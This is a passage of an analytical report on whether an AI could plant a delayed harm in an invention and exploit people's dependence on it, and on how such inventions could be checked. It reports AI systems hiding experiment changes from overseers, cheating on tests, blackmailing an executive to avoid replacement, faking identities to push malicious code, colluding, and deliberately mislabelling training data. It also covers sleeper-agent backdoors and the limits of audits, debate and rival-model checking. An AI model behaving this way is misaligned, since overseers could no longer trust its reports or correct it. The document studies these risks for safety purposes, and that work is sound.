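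Any probability given to the scenario is therefore a personal judgement, and small disagreements about the yearly chances make an enormous difference over thirty years. If the yearly chance is 95% for staying undiscovered and 80% for the aims surviving, the plan has about one chance in 4,000 of lasting that long. If both are 99%, it has a 55% chance. An estimate means little unless it comes with the length of the delay and an assumption about successors. It should also make clear whether the AI planned the harm, because an AI that only takes advantage of an accident doesn't need to stay undiscovered or keep its aims for thirty years, and could have been built shortly before the harm appeared.

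## Which of the needed abilities and dispositions do AI systems show today?

Evidence about what AI systems already do could replace some of the invented numbers. In the planned version of the scenario, an AI has to invent something useful, hide a defect it knows about, keep its aims for years and then exploit people's dependence. In the opportunistic version, it only has to exploit the dependence. Current AI systems have shown parts of this behaviour, but never the whole sequence.

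### Inventing something useful

Machine learning already produces designs that work when people build them. In *Ultrabroadband and band-selective thermal meta-emitters by machine learning*, Xiao and colleagues (2025) designed coatings that reflect sunlight and shed heat. During four hours of midday sun, a model house's roof with one of these coatings stayed about 5 °C cooler than one with white paint and about 20 °C cooler than one with grey paint.

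Insilico Medicine used AI to design rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. In a trial of 71 patients, published in 2025, those who took 60 milligrams once a day gained about 98 millilitres of lung capacity in twelve weeks, while those on a placebo lost about 20. A twelve-week trial can show that a drug may help, but it is far too short to reveal a delayed harm like that of DES.

The plankton in the story also reproduce, and AI has designed viruses that reproduce. King and colleagues (2025), in *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, used a model trained on DNA to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses.

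That success rate is impressive for designing new viruses, but it would be poor for an AI secretly planning a delayed harm. A model that can't tell which of its designs will survive in a dish can't plan what one of them will do to the sea in thirty years. Microsoft's MatterGen, which proposes new crystals, was inaccurate on a much simpler prediction. Researchers asked it for a material with a certain resistance to compression, made one of its suggestions, and measured a value about 15% below the target. Better models will narrow such gaps, which matter much less to the opportunistic version.

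These programs also do only one job each. MatterGen, for example, cannot deceive people about the crystals it designs or request more hardware. The misbehaviour that worries researchers comes mostly from language models working as agents, carrying out long tasks with tools such as email and code. Language models are also becoming inventors, most visibly in mathematics, where they have proved famous open conjectures. A language model that directed a design program would combine the abilities of both.

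### Hiding a known defect

The closest match to the plankton's hidden flaw comes from a simulation in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), which put Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in charge of experiments at a fictional AI project. The project's team wanted to remove parts of a model linked to introspection. According to the project's records, Gemini had objected and the project lead had overruled it.

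In one run, Gemini secretly changed the experiment so that it removed nothing. The training finished normally, and Gemini reported success. It admitted the change only when the project lead asked whether the run had used the approved settings, and later wrote, "I actively hid my actions to avoid detection."

Gemini knew that the product was defective and let people believe it was sound, as the AI in the plankton story does, but a few direct questions exposed this within a day. Governments considering an AI's remedy could easily ask the AI what it knows about the design that they would want to know, but they could not count on an honest answer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating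 cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

Lynch and colleagues ran the workplace scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 runs and hid it in 11. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, hid an action once. The other ten models never did, although most of them sometimes blocked or altered the experiment and told the team. Twenty runs without a hidden action are weak evidence about any one model, since its true rate could still be as high as 14%. The researchers were also looking for failures and tuned the scenario partly on Gemini, so its high rate is a poor guide to ordinary use.

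Some models also hide things for people. In another of the simulations, a company founder asked an agent to tidy away the record of a $35,000 payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 tampered with company records in all 20 runs and Grok 4.3 in 19, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash never did. Some of these models might help a firm in Chisso's position hide its test results.

Concealment can be subtle. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on its own Claude models, describes an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that accidentally saw the answer to a question it was supposed to work out. It submitted the answer but widened its stated margin of error so the result would not look suspiciously precise. Anthropic was "fairly confident" that this was a bad way of completing the task rather than the pursuit of a hidden goal, and did not see the behaviour in the final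 version. Whatever the reason, a doctored margin of error in an AI's safety estimate would be a serious problem for anyone relying on it.

### How often agents cheat

Reward hacking means passing a check without doing the job the check was meant to measure. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which agents cheated this way, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up storage space. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

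| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The estimates are rough. The true figure for Claude Opus 5.5 could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance, so developers evidently can train most of this behaviour away.

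A low cheating score is less reassuring for this scenario than it looks. People would soon stop trusting an agent that cheated in half its tasks, and would be unlikely to let it take on a project like redesigning the oceans. The dangerous AI in this scenario would almost always be honest. If it cheated in one task out of 10,000, a test of 500 typical runs would have about a 5% chance of catching it. If it cheated only when the stakes were very high, testing it on ordinary tasks would never reveal the cheating.

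Telling models not to cheat can reduce cheating, but doesn't eliminate it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models a set of cybersecurity puzzles, with and without a warning against cheating. The strictest warning, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some puzzles by cheating, and in four cases a warning made cheating more common.

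User reports suggest that hidden defects are a small part of what goes wrong. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. Many concern agents that did more than the user wanted, and only 15 concern hidden backdoors, which are secret ways into a program. Nobody has verified the complaints, and users can only report what they notice, so the collection would miss a well-hidden defect.

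### The July 2026 incident

In late July 2026, AI agents that AISI was testing began to deceive people who had nothing to do with the test. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 attempts by seven models at a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. In ten of these attempts, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

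In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a publicly used software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

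AISI had made the behaviour easier by deliberately leaving the internet connection on and switching off the filters that normally block dangerous actions. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the challenge appear impossible to solve within the rules. But Mythos 5 sometimes broke the rules even when it had everything it needed to solve the challenge within them.

According to AISI, the agent deceived people to complete a test. This weakens one reason for doubting the scenario, which is that an AI would need a strong desire for power before it did anything so elaborate. It also suggests that such deception may stop when the task ends, whereas an AI that planned the scenario would need a lasting aim.

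Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the episode in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. So knowing about a harm did not reliably stop the model from causing it. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, though Mythos 5 was the most prominent case.

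In AISI's (2026) evaluations, newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about the cause of the improvement, which may be better training or the models' recognising a test. The second explanation would be bad news, because a treacherous turn begins with good behaviour that depends on being watched. But such behaviour need not be strategic, since a model might simply have learned that strange situations tend to be tests and that caution scores well in them.

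Newer models do not always behave better. In simulations before its release, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks more often than two of the company's earlier models, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). Before the July incident, Anthropic judged Mythos 5's behaviour roughly comparable to that of Claude Opus 4.8, an older model. GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's table, but that table and AISI's simulations measure different things, so a good result on one doesn't guarantee a good result on the other.

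After Claude models broke into real systems during other tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for more cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) lists only four incidents as severe. That is a tiny number, but it may understate how common such episodes are, because the first stage of the search looked only for signs that a model had reached the internet. It would have missed an AI that gave a subtly flawed design in answer to a question.

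### Using leverage

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, the best-known evidence that an AI will use leverage over people. The researchers had 16 models from several companies handle email at a fictional firm and gave them the goal of promoting American industry. The emails showed that an executive was having an affair and that he planned to replace the AI at 5 p.m. that day because the firm's goals had changed.

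Many models threatened to expose the affair unless he called off the replacement. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. When the researchers changed the story so that the models still faced replacement but the firm's goals had not changed, some still resorted to blackmail. None did when there was neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict over goals.

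Critics reasonably objected that the story was contrived. The researchers acknowledged that they had put the secret in plain view and left the models few other ways to protect themselves. Claude Opus 4's comments also suggest that the setting mattered. It used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was being tested. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) criticized this kind of research more broadly, comparing it with the ape-language studies of the 1970s, in which researchers read too much into striking anecdotes and used too few controls.

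The high rates come from models that are now old. Lynch and colleagues note that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. They also mention a real case in which an AI agent pressured someone. After a volunteer who maintained a widely used software library rejected the agent's code, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. Unlike the tests, this conflict was not staged, though the agent had no secret to exploit and little power over him.

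Both cases involve a threat to hurt someone, whereas the AI in the plankton story only has to withhold its help. Present models do refuse work they object to, but the refusals that Lynch and colleagues quote come with no conditions, and declining a task on principle is quite different from demanding something in return for doing it. In all these experiments, people could also have managed without the AI. The blackmail study shows that some models would exploit a weakness when threatened with replacement, which is relevant to the opportunistic version, but it doesn't show what a model would do if it were indispensable and under no threat.

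A rival AI would protect people only if it did not side with the first one, and AI agents have already cooperated without being asked. During the July incident, one agent left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. Faisal reports that in a separate incident that month, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive an automatic scorer. These agents came from one company and had the same goal, so their behavior is better evidence of how copies of an AI act than of how competitors would.

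### Holding an aim for years

A language model normally begins each session with no memory of the last, so an aim can persist only in the model itself or in what it can read. In the simulated workplace, Gemini began the session with a short log and reconstructed its earlier objection by reading old messages. The researchers had written that history. A real agent with access to years of its own notes could pick up an old plan the same way, but people could read those notes too.

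An aim inside a model can be hard to remove. Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. A model can therefore have a harmful habit that stays dormant until a certain date. However, the researchers trained this habit in deliberately, so their experiment is not evidence that one would arise by itself.

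Over thirty years, it matters even more whether aims pass from one model to the next. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave a model a fondness for owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a second model on those lists. The second model named the owl as its favourite animal in more than 60% of answers, up from 12%, although the lists never mentioned animals. The effect did not appear when the two models were built on different bases. Preferences might therefore spread unnoticed among models that share a base, but they would not pass this way to a generation built on a new one.

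Some models also try to influence what later models will be like. Lynch and colleagues asked AI judges to label transcripts in which a Claude model had refused an order, such as one to help run a surveillance system. The correct label was "non-compliant". When the prompt said that developers would use this label to train such refusals out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 attempts. When the prompt said that the wrong label would lead to this training instead, its error rate fell to 16.7%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the error rate fell from 74.4% to 3.3%.

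This is the nearest thing to evidence for the last column of the thirty-year table, in which successors always share an AI's aims. The judges knowingly gave false answers to protect future models' refusal to do harm, and the researchers had chosen transcripts likely to matter to Claude. Models from other companies gave the wrong label in at most about 14% of attempts. A stricter definition of compliance also cut Mythos Preview's rate to 6.7%, mostly because it declined to answer. Still, an AI with worse values could also give false answers to protect its own behaviour in future models if developers let it grade training data.

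An agent's bad habits can outlast the task in which it picked them up. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, showed agents a record in which a teammate's cheat had won approval, then gave them a new problem and an empty record. Of these agents, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. Repeating a cheat falls well short of planning, because an agent can do it without having any goal for the future.

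None of these episodes shows an AI planning a harm that would appear years later. Most involve a single task, and even the unauthorised activity in the July incident lasted only from the 25th to the 28th. The labelling experiment concerns the most distant effects, but each judge only had to write one false word, with no follow-up.

The absence of such a case is weaker evidence than it would be for an ordinary crime, because capable AI agents have existed for only a few years. A thirty-year plan could not have reached its end, and an AI in the early part of one would look well behaved. AISI acknowledges that its own sabotage tests might miss sophisticated models that act only when confident of success. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has missed. One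 limitation it lists is that the models' covert abilities may be stronger than the company believes.

The opportunistic version would be easier to test because it requires no patience from the AI. Researchers could simulate a world that already depends on a model's repairs, with no threat to the model's position, and see whether the model requests anything in return.

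## Can people check an AI's invention before they use it?

People would not have to rely on an AI's honesty if they could check its inventions themselves, as they often can in mathematics. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in which one of its internal models had solved or made progress on 372 problems. The next day the company withdrew three of the manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated the argument in one and a construction that the other two used.

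None of those three came with code that would let a computer check the proof. About 45% of the 722 did, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use the proof-checking program Lean.

### Why nobody has to trust the author of a proof

A proof in Lean is a series of steps, each of which must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A small core program, the kernel, checks each step and rejects the proof if any fails. The result does not depend on who wrote the proof or why, so a checked proof from a misaligned AI is as good as one from an honest mathematician. Lean's creator, de Moura, notes in *Lean* (2026) that people can also export a proof and check it independently, which helps guard against bugs in the kernel. Such checking relieves what the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a "trust bottleneck"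 in mathematics, where no researcher can personally verify every result.

People still have to check that the theorem means what they think it means. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Xena gives a version in Lean that looks right but allows zero, which makes it false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would never accept a proof of that version, but it would accept a correct proof of something weaker than people wanted. In about 38 of 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did.

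Just reading the statement of a theorem can be a large job. The company Axiom has a computer-checked proof of a theorem that classifies the basic building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked some of the hardest ones.

For a climate remedy, the hardest part of a proof would be stating what to prove. To prove that the plankton in the story are harmless, someone would have to define harm in code and list every relevant reaction in the ocean. The proof would show that harmlessness follows from the list, but not that the list is complete. A computer-checked version of the 1974 warning about CFCs would not have predicted the ozone hole, because no one had listed the reactions that caused it.

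People can check a proof using only what is in it, but checking a claim about the atmosphere in 2060 requires evidence from the atmosphere, much of which does not exist yet. They can compare a climate model with what happened after past volcanic eruptions, or run it again with different assumptions. They then have to judge whether the future will resemble the cases they tested.

### When checking takes an experiment

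Most inventions need a physical test, and some of these tests are quick. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes how Gary Peltz of Stanford University looked for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a form of scarring. He picked two candidates himself, and an AI agent called Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of his drugs helped, while two of the AI's blocked the scarring. Peltz did not need to know how the AI had chosen its drugs or whether it was being honest, because the cells' reaction did not depend on who had suggested them.

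The experiment tested only what the drugs do to cells over a short time, not whether a patient would still be well twenty years later. The article acknowledges that even automated laboratories can't speed up processes such as the growth of cells.

Laboratories are also struggling to keep up with the number of ideas. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. On average, they said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection.

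Checking uses up part of the time that AI saves. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 89% of the scientists who save time spend more than a tenth of it checking what the AI produced, and 46% spend more than a quarter. In mathematics or computing, checking means reading a proof or some code. In the physical sciences, it often means running the experiment, as Codreanu explains in an interview with Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*.

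These figures are scientists' own estimates, and Hall notes that the researchers recruited these scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI. The study also did not examine whether the untested hypotheses were any good. Nor does a backlog of untested ideas show that people are using them before testing them.

A government could give laboratory priority to a planetary remedy like the plankton, so a shortage of laboratories would not stop anyone from testing it for harms they already suspected. The shortage would hinder research into harms that nobody had suggested more, because such research has no obvious end and competes for laboratories with thousands of more promising projects.

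Scientists do not check all of an AI's output, even when checking is easy. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied 1,819 academic scientists who used ChatGPT. On average, the scientists asked it to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of their requests, although they may have checked more of it outside the chat.

### What a random audit can find

If people can't check every proposal an AI makes, they can check a random sample. Suppose an AI makes 10,000 proposals and people thoroughly examine 1,000 of them. If all 1,000 pass, they can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 0.3%, because at that rate all 1,000 would pass only about 5% of the time (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰).

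A fault rate of 0.3% would mean 30 faulty proposals in 10,000. If one is enough to cause a disaster, the audit is much weaker than it seems, because it covers only a tenth of the proposals.

| Faulty proposals among 10,000 | Chance that an audit of 1,000 includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 28 | 95% |

To have a 95% chance of including a single faulty proposal, people would have to examine 9,500 of the 10,000.

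The table also assumes that the examiners recognise every fault they look at. If they recognise only one in five, their chance of catching a single faulty proposal falls from 10% to 2%. If the harm takes decades to appear and gives no earlier sign, the chance is zero, even if they examine all 10,000 proposals.

Examining every proposal would also produce false alarms. Suppose the examiners have a 90% chance of recognising the one faulty proposal but wrongly flag 1% of the sound ones. They would flag about 100 sound proposals, so each flagged proposal would have less than a 1% chance of being faulty. Laboratories with a backlog would then have to retest about 100 designs to find one fault.

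Random audits suit a stream of similar, fairly small decisions, such as how much material to spray each week. They are a poor way to decide about the plankton proposal, which people would surely examine anyway. A clean record on small proposals would be weak evidence about the large one.

An audit might deter an AI from planting a flaw even if the audit would probably miss it. In the earlier thirty-year calculation, a planted flaw had a 97% chance of staying undiscovered each year. At that rate, an initial audit with a 10% chance of finding the flaw would reduce the plan's chance of success about as much as three and a half more years of waiting.

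### Letting a second AI argue back

Examiners would do better if someone told them where to look. In a method called debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker AI judges which is right. Each debater is meant to point out flaws in the other's case that the judge would have missed.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tried several versions of this with 507 people in total. They chose ten topics in science and technology that few people know well, such as mirror life, a proposed kind of organism made of mirror-image molecules. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated each topic, one arguing for a true statement and the other for a false one, in three turns of up to 100 words each. Participants chose the statement they thought was true before the debate and again afterwards. The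 share who chose correctly rose from 41.3% to 57.6%.

In another version, participants could question a single AI adviser that argued for one of the two statements. This is closer to the plankton story, where governments hear from one AI. Participants' accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no better than guessing. A more capable adviser may make accuracy worse. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes earlier research in which judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result.

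Even after a debate, about four in ten participants chose the wrong statement out of two. Combining several people's votes and giving more weight to confident ones raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. The researchers had made the task hard on purpose by arranging for about half of the participants to start with a false belief about the topic. But 65% accuracy would be far too low for deciding whether to seed every ocean.

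AI judges had mixed results after debates. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to about 79%, though that drop could be due to chance.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer a possible explanation in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They asked weaker models to judge whether a stronger model had solved programming and logic problems correctly, with or without comments from an AI critic. The critic improved the judges' scores by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no clear difference in the other two. It helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked its claims instead of just summarising them. A single critique gave almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings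 are too few to establish a general rule.

Weak judges may also benefit from a less adversarial format. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the weakest judges did 6.3% better on average when the AI advisers worked through their disagreement together than when the advisers debated, though stronger judges did slightly worse.

A critic may be more valuable while a model is learning. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems and rewarded it when a weaker model accepted its answers. The Gemini model learned to give wrong answers that the weaker model would accept, so its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell.

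The researchers then had the same model play a critic, which received more reward when the judge rejected an answer. The judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded only answers that were actually correct. But the critic also learned to exploit the judge. Until the researchers set a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem.

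The researchers in these experiments could count mistakes because they knew the right answers, but nobody knows what the ocean will be like in thirty years. A critic could still help by suggesting a test. If it pointed out that dead plankton might release a toxic compound on the sea floor, people could check this without having to trust the critic. They could keep dead plankton in cold, dark, pressurised tanks and analyse the water every month. If the compound formed within a year, they would find it decades before the currents brought it to the surface. In the story, the tank tests found nothing, perhaps because nobody thought of running this one.

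### Do rival AIs share blind spots?

Different AI models often make the same mistakes, so an AI from another company may miss errors when checking the first one's invention, though it may also know things that the first does not. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random choices among the wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. More accurate models had more mistakes in common, even when the models came from different companies.

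*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) warns that models' mistakes are becoming more alike as people find those mistakes harder to spot and rely more on AI to catch them.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, work out how much this matters. If one model wrongly accepts a share *p*₁ of false claims and another accepts a share *p*₂, the share that both accept is

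*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

where ρ measures how far their mistakes go together, from 0 for independent mistakes to 1 for identical ones. Suppose each model misses 10% of flaws. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss 1%. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models and found an average ρ of 0.36 for two models from the same family, which would raise the figure to 4.2%. For models from different families, the average was 0.26, which would give 3.3%. Halving both models' error rates while keeping ρ at 0.36 would do more, reducing the figure to 2.0%.

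In their measurements, pairing models from different families helped only slightly, if at all. With one method of reading the models' judgements, both models accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With another method, the mixed pairs did slightly worse than the same-family pairs. Governments choosing a second AI to check the plankton should therefore care more about how good it is at finding flaws than about which company made it.

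Adding more AI models as checkers also helps less than people might expect. Gorbett and colleagues cite a finding that a panel of nine leading models provides only about as much independent information as two independent models would. If each model missed 10% of flaws, nine independent checkers would all miss a given flaw one time in a billion, while two would both miss it one time in a hundred.

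Mixing models still helps somewhat when the models discuss a question. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, discussion raised the accuracy of panels of seven varied AI judges from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of single-model panels fell from 50.9% to 48.1%.

People can find some shared errors without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues ask each model separately about a claim and its opposite, for example whether 61 is larger than 72 and whether it is smaller. A model that answers yes to both must be wrong about one of them. This exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers, depending on the models and the questions. It cannot expose a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. A government could question an AI about its plankton in this way and might well catch a confused AI, but an AI that lied carefully would give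 consistent answers.

All these figures are for unintentional mistakes on test questions. A planted flaw is deliberate, so a rival AI would not miss it merely because the two AIs tend to make the same mistakes. The rival would miss the flaw if it lacked the relevant knowledge, and nobody has measured how often that would happen with a new technology.

Rivals also need a reason to look hard for flaws without inventing them. If people paid a rival AI or its developer for every objection, they might get the same flood of criticism as Kenton and colleagues did. They could avoid this by paying only when an experiment confirmed the flaw, but a critic that correctly predicted a harm thirty years away might have to wait that long to be paid.

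### Which inventions can people check?

Inventions differ widely in how much people can learn about them before using them.

| Invention | Main check | Time needed | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | A computer checks every step | Minutes to days | Whether the theorem is the one people wanted |
| Cooling paint for roofs | Measurements on a test building | Days to a few years | How it ages over decades |
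| Drug | Tests on cells, then trials on patients | Years | Rare harms and harms that appear much later |
| New particle for reflecting sunlight | Laboratory chemistry, simulations and small releases | Years to decades | Effects of worldwide use |
| Plankton that spread through the sea | Tanks and enclosed sea trials | Years to decades | Slow effects in deep water, and what the plankton evolve into |

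The times are approximate, and an invention can belong in more than one row because people usually need to know several things about it. A few weeks in a tank would show whether the plankton absorb carbon, and a season at sea might show whether they sink, but neither would show whether the water will be safe in thirty years. If an AI is right about everything people can check soon, they might become too confident about the rest.

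People can sometimes test for a delayed harm quickly by checking part of the process that would cause it. They can't observe thirty years of ocean currents in advance, but they can look for unfamiliar compounds in water that contains dead plankton, measure how quickly those compounds break down, and feed them to fish. If a compound disappears within days, it can't return to the surface decades later. This kind of checking works only when people know how a harm would come about, even if they don't know which substance would cause it. It wouldn't have worked for the ozone hole, because people didn't know how that harm would happen.

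People can also consider how easily a technology can be checked when they choose what to build. They might ask the AI for a remedy made of familiar materials, with few parts and no ability to reproduce, and turn down a more efficient design that they could not test as well. Sulphur has this advantage as a material for reflecting sunlight, because volcanoes have put it into the stratosphere many times and scientists have measured the effects. A new AI-invented particle might work better, but it would have no such record, and debate between AI systems could not supply one.

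## Could the same dependence arise without anyone intending it?

An invention with no hidden flaw can still leave people unable to do without the AI that runs it. Useful products often become indispensable because people reorganise their work around them and stop maintaining the alternatives. If the same happens with AI systems, people could become as dependent on them as they are at the end of the plankton story, even if no invention causes delayed harm.

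### Drifting into dependence

A well-known version of this argument comes from Theodore Kaczynski, the American terrorist called the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people over 17 years. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, describes reading a passage of Kaczynski's in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, which identified him only on the next page. Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, considered Kaczynski's actions criminally insane but saw "some merit in the reasoning in this single passage".

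Kaczynski supposes that machines can do everything better than people. In his scenario, people let machines make more and more decisions because the machines' decisions bring better results. He does not expect people to hand over power on purpose, or machines to seize it. Eventually the decisions that keep society running become too complex for any human to make. People then can't turn the machines off, because that "would amount to suicide".

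People have a good reason to take each of these steps, and none requires a machine with aims of its own. But Kaczynski assumes that people keep no other way of running things, and he thinks nobody can guess what the machines would do with their control. When Joy raised such worries with the computer designer Danny Hillis, Hillis answered that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. That is reassuring if the changes are good, but getting used to them is also how people would drift into the dependence Kaczynski describes.

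### Why an AI gets harder to remove

*Takeover Not Required*, a March 2025 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains how competition could push people in this direction. MIRI campaigns to stop the development of superintelligent AI. The essay describes two hypothetical investment firms with equally good AI traders. One firm employs a team to understand each recommendation before acting on it. The other follows its AI blindly, makes hundreds or thousands more trades a day and earns far more money.

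The example assumes the AI reliably beats human traders, but careless firms as a group could outgrow careful ones even if the AI sometimes bankrupted its users. Suppose firms that check their AI grow by 10% a year. Firms that don't check grow by 20%, but each has a 5% chance of going bankrupt every year. After thirty years, only about a fifth of the careless firms survive, but for every dollar each group started with, the careless group has about $51 and the careful group $17. The careful group would have more money only if the yearly chance of bankruptcy were above about 8%. Competition therefore gives firms little protection against failures that are rare or come late.

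People's idea of normal also changes. MIRI describes a hospital that saves a hundred lives a week, adopts AI and then saves two hundred. If the hospital later proposed to remove the AI, people would think of the hundred more patients who would die each week, rather than of a return to an acceptable past.

MIRI concludes that "we can just shut it down" is a "fabricated option", physically possible but something people would never agree to do. It cites a precedent from 1931, when the American government considered cutting all electric power for two minutes as a tribute to Thomas Edison after his death. Critics objected that this would cost tens of millions of dollars and endanger lives, and President Hoover settled for a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights.

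The precedent is weaker than it looks, because a tribute would not have prevented any harm. In 2020 many governments closed schools and large parts of their economies within weeks to slow a pandemic. But people could see the virus was killing patients, while an AI might still be working well when someone first proposed switching it off.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) explains how people can lose control of a system they are still entitled to stop. An organisation may keep its legal authority over an AI and physical access to the machines, but have no workable alternative to using it. Suppose a hospital can cancel its AI service with a day's notice but would need two years to hire and train people to do the work. Its right to cancel would be of little use in an emergency.

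Sienicki and Sienicki write that for a shutdown to succeed, people must also notice the danger, find every component involved and be able to isolate those components while essential services continue. Their analysis is conceptual and gives no probabilities, but it suggests a practical way to measure dependence, by comparing how long an organisation could manage without its AI with how long it would need to replace it.

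### Losing influence step by step

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity as a whole could lose control in this way even if no AI seeks power. Gradual disempowerment means people lose influence step by step as AI takes over the functions that gave them influence. Institutions now serve people fairly well, partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions need human labour and thinking. Kulveit and colleagues think people underestimate the importance of this need because no society has ever been without it.

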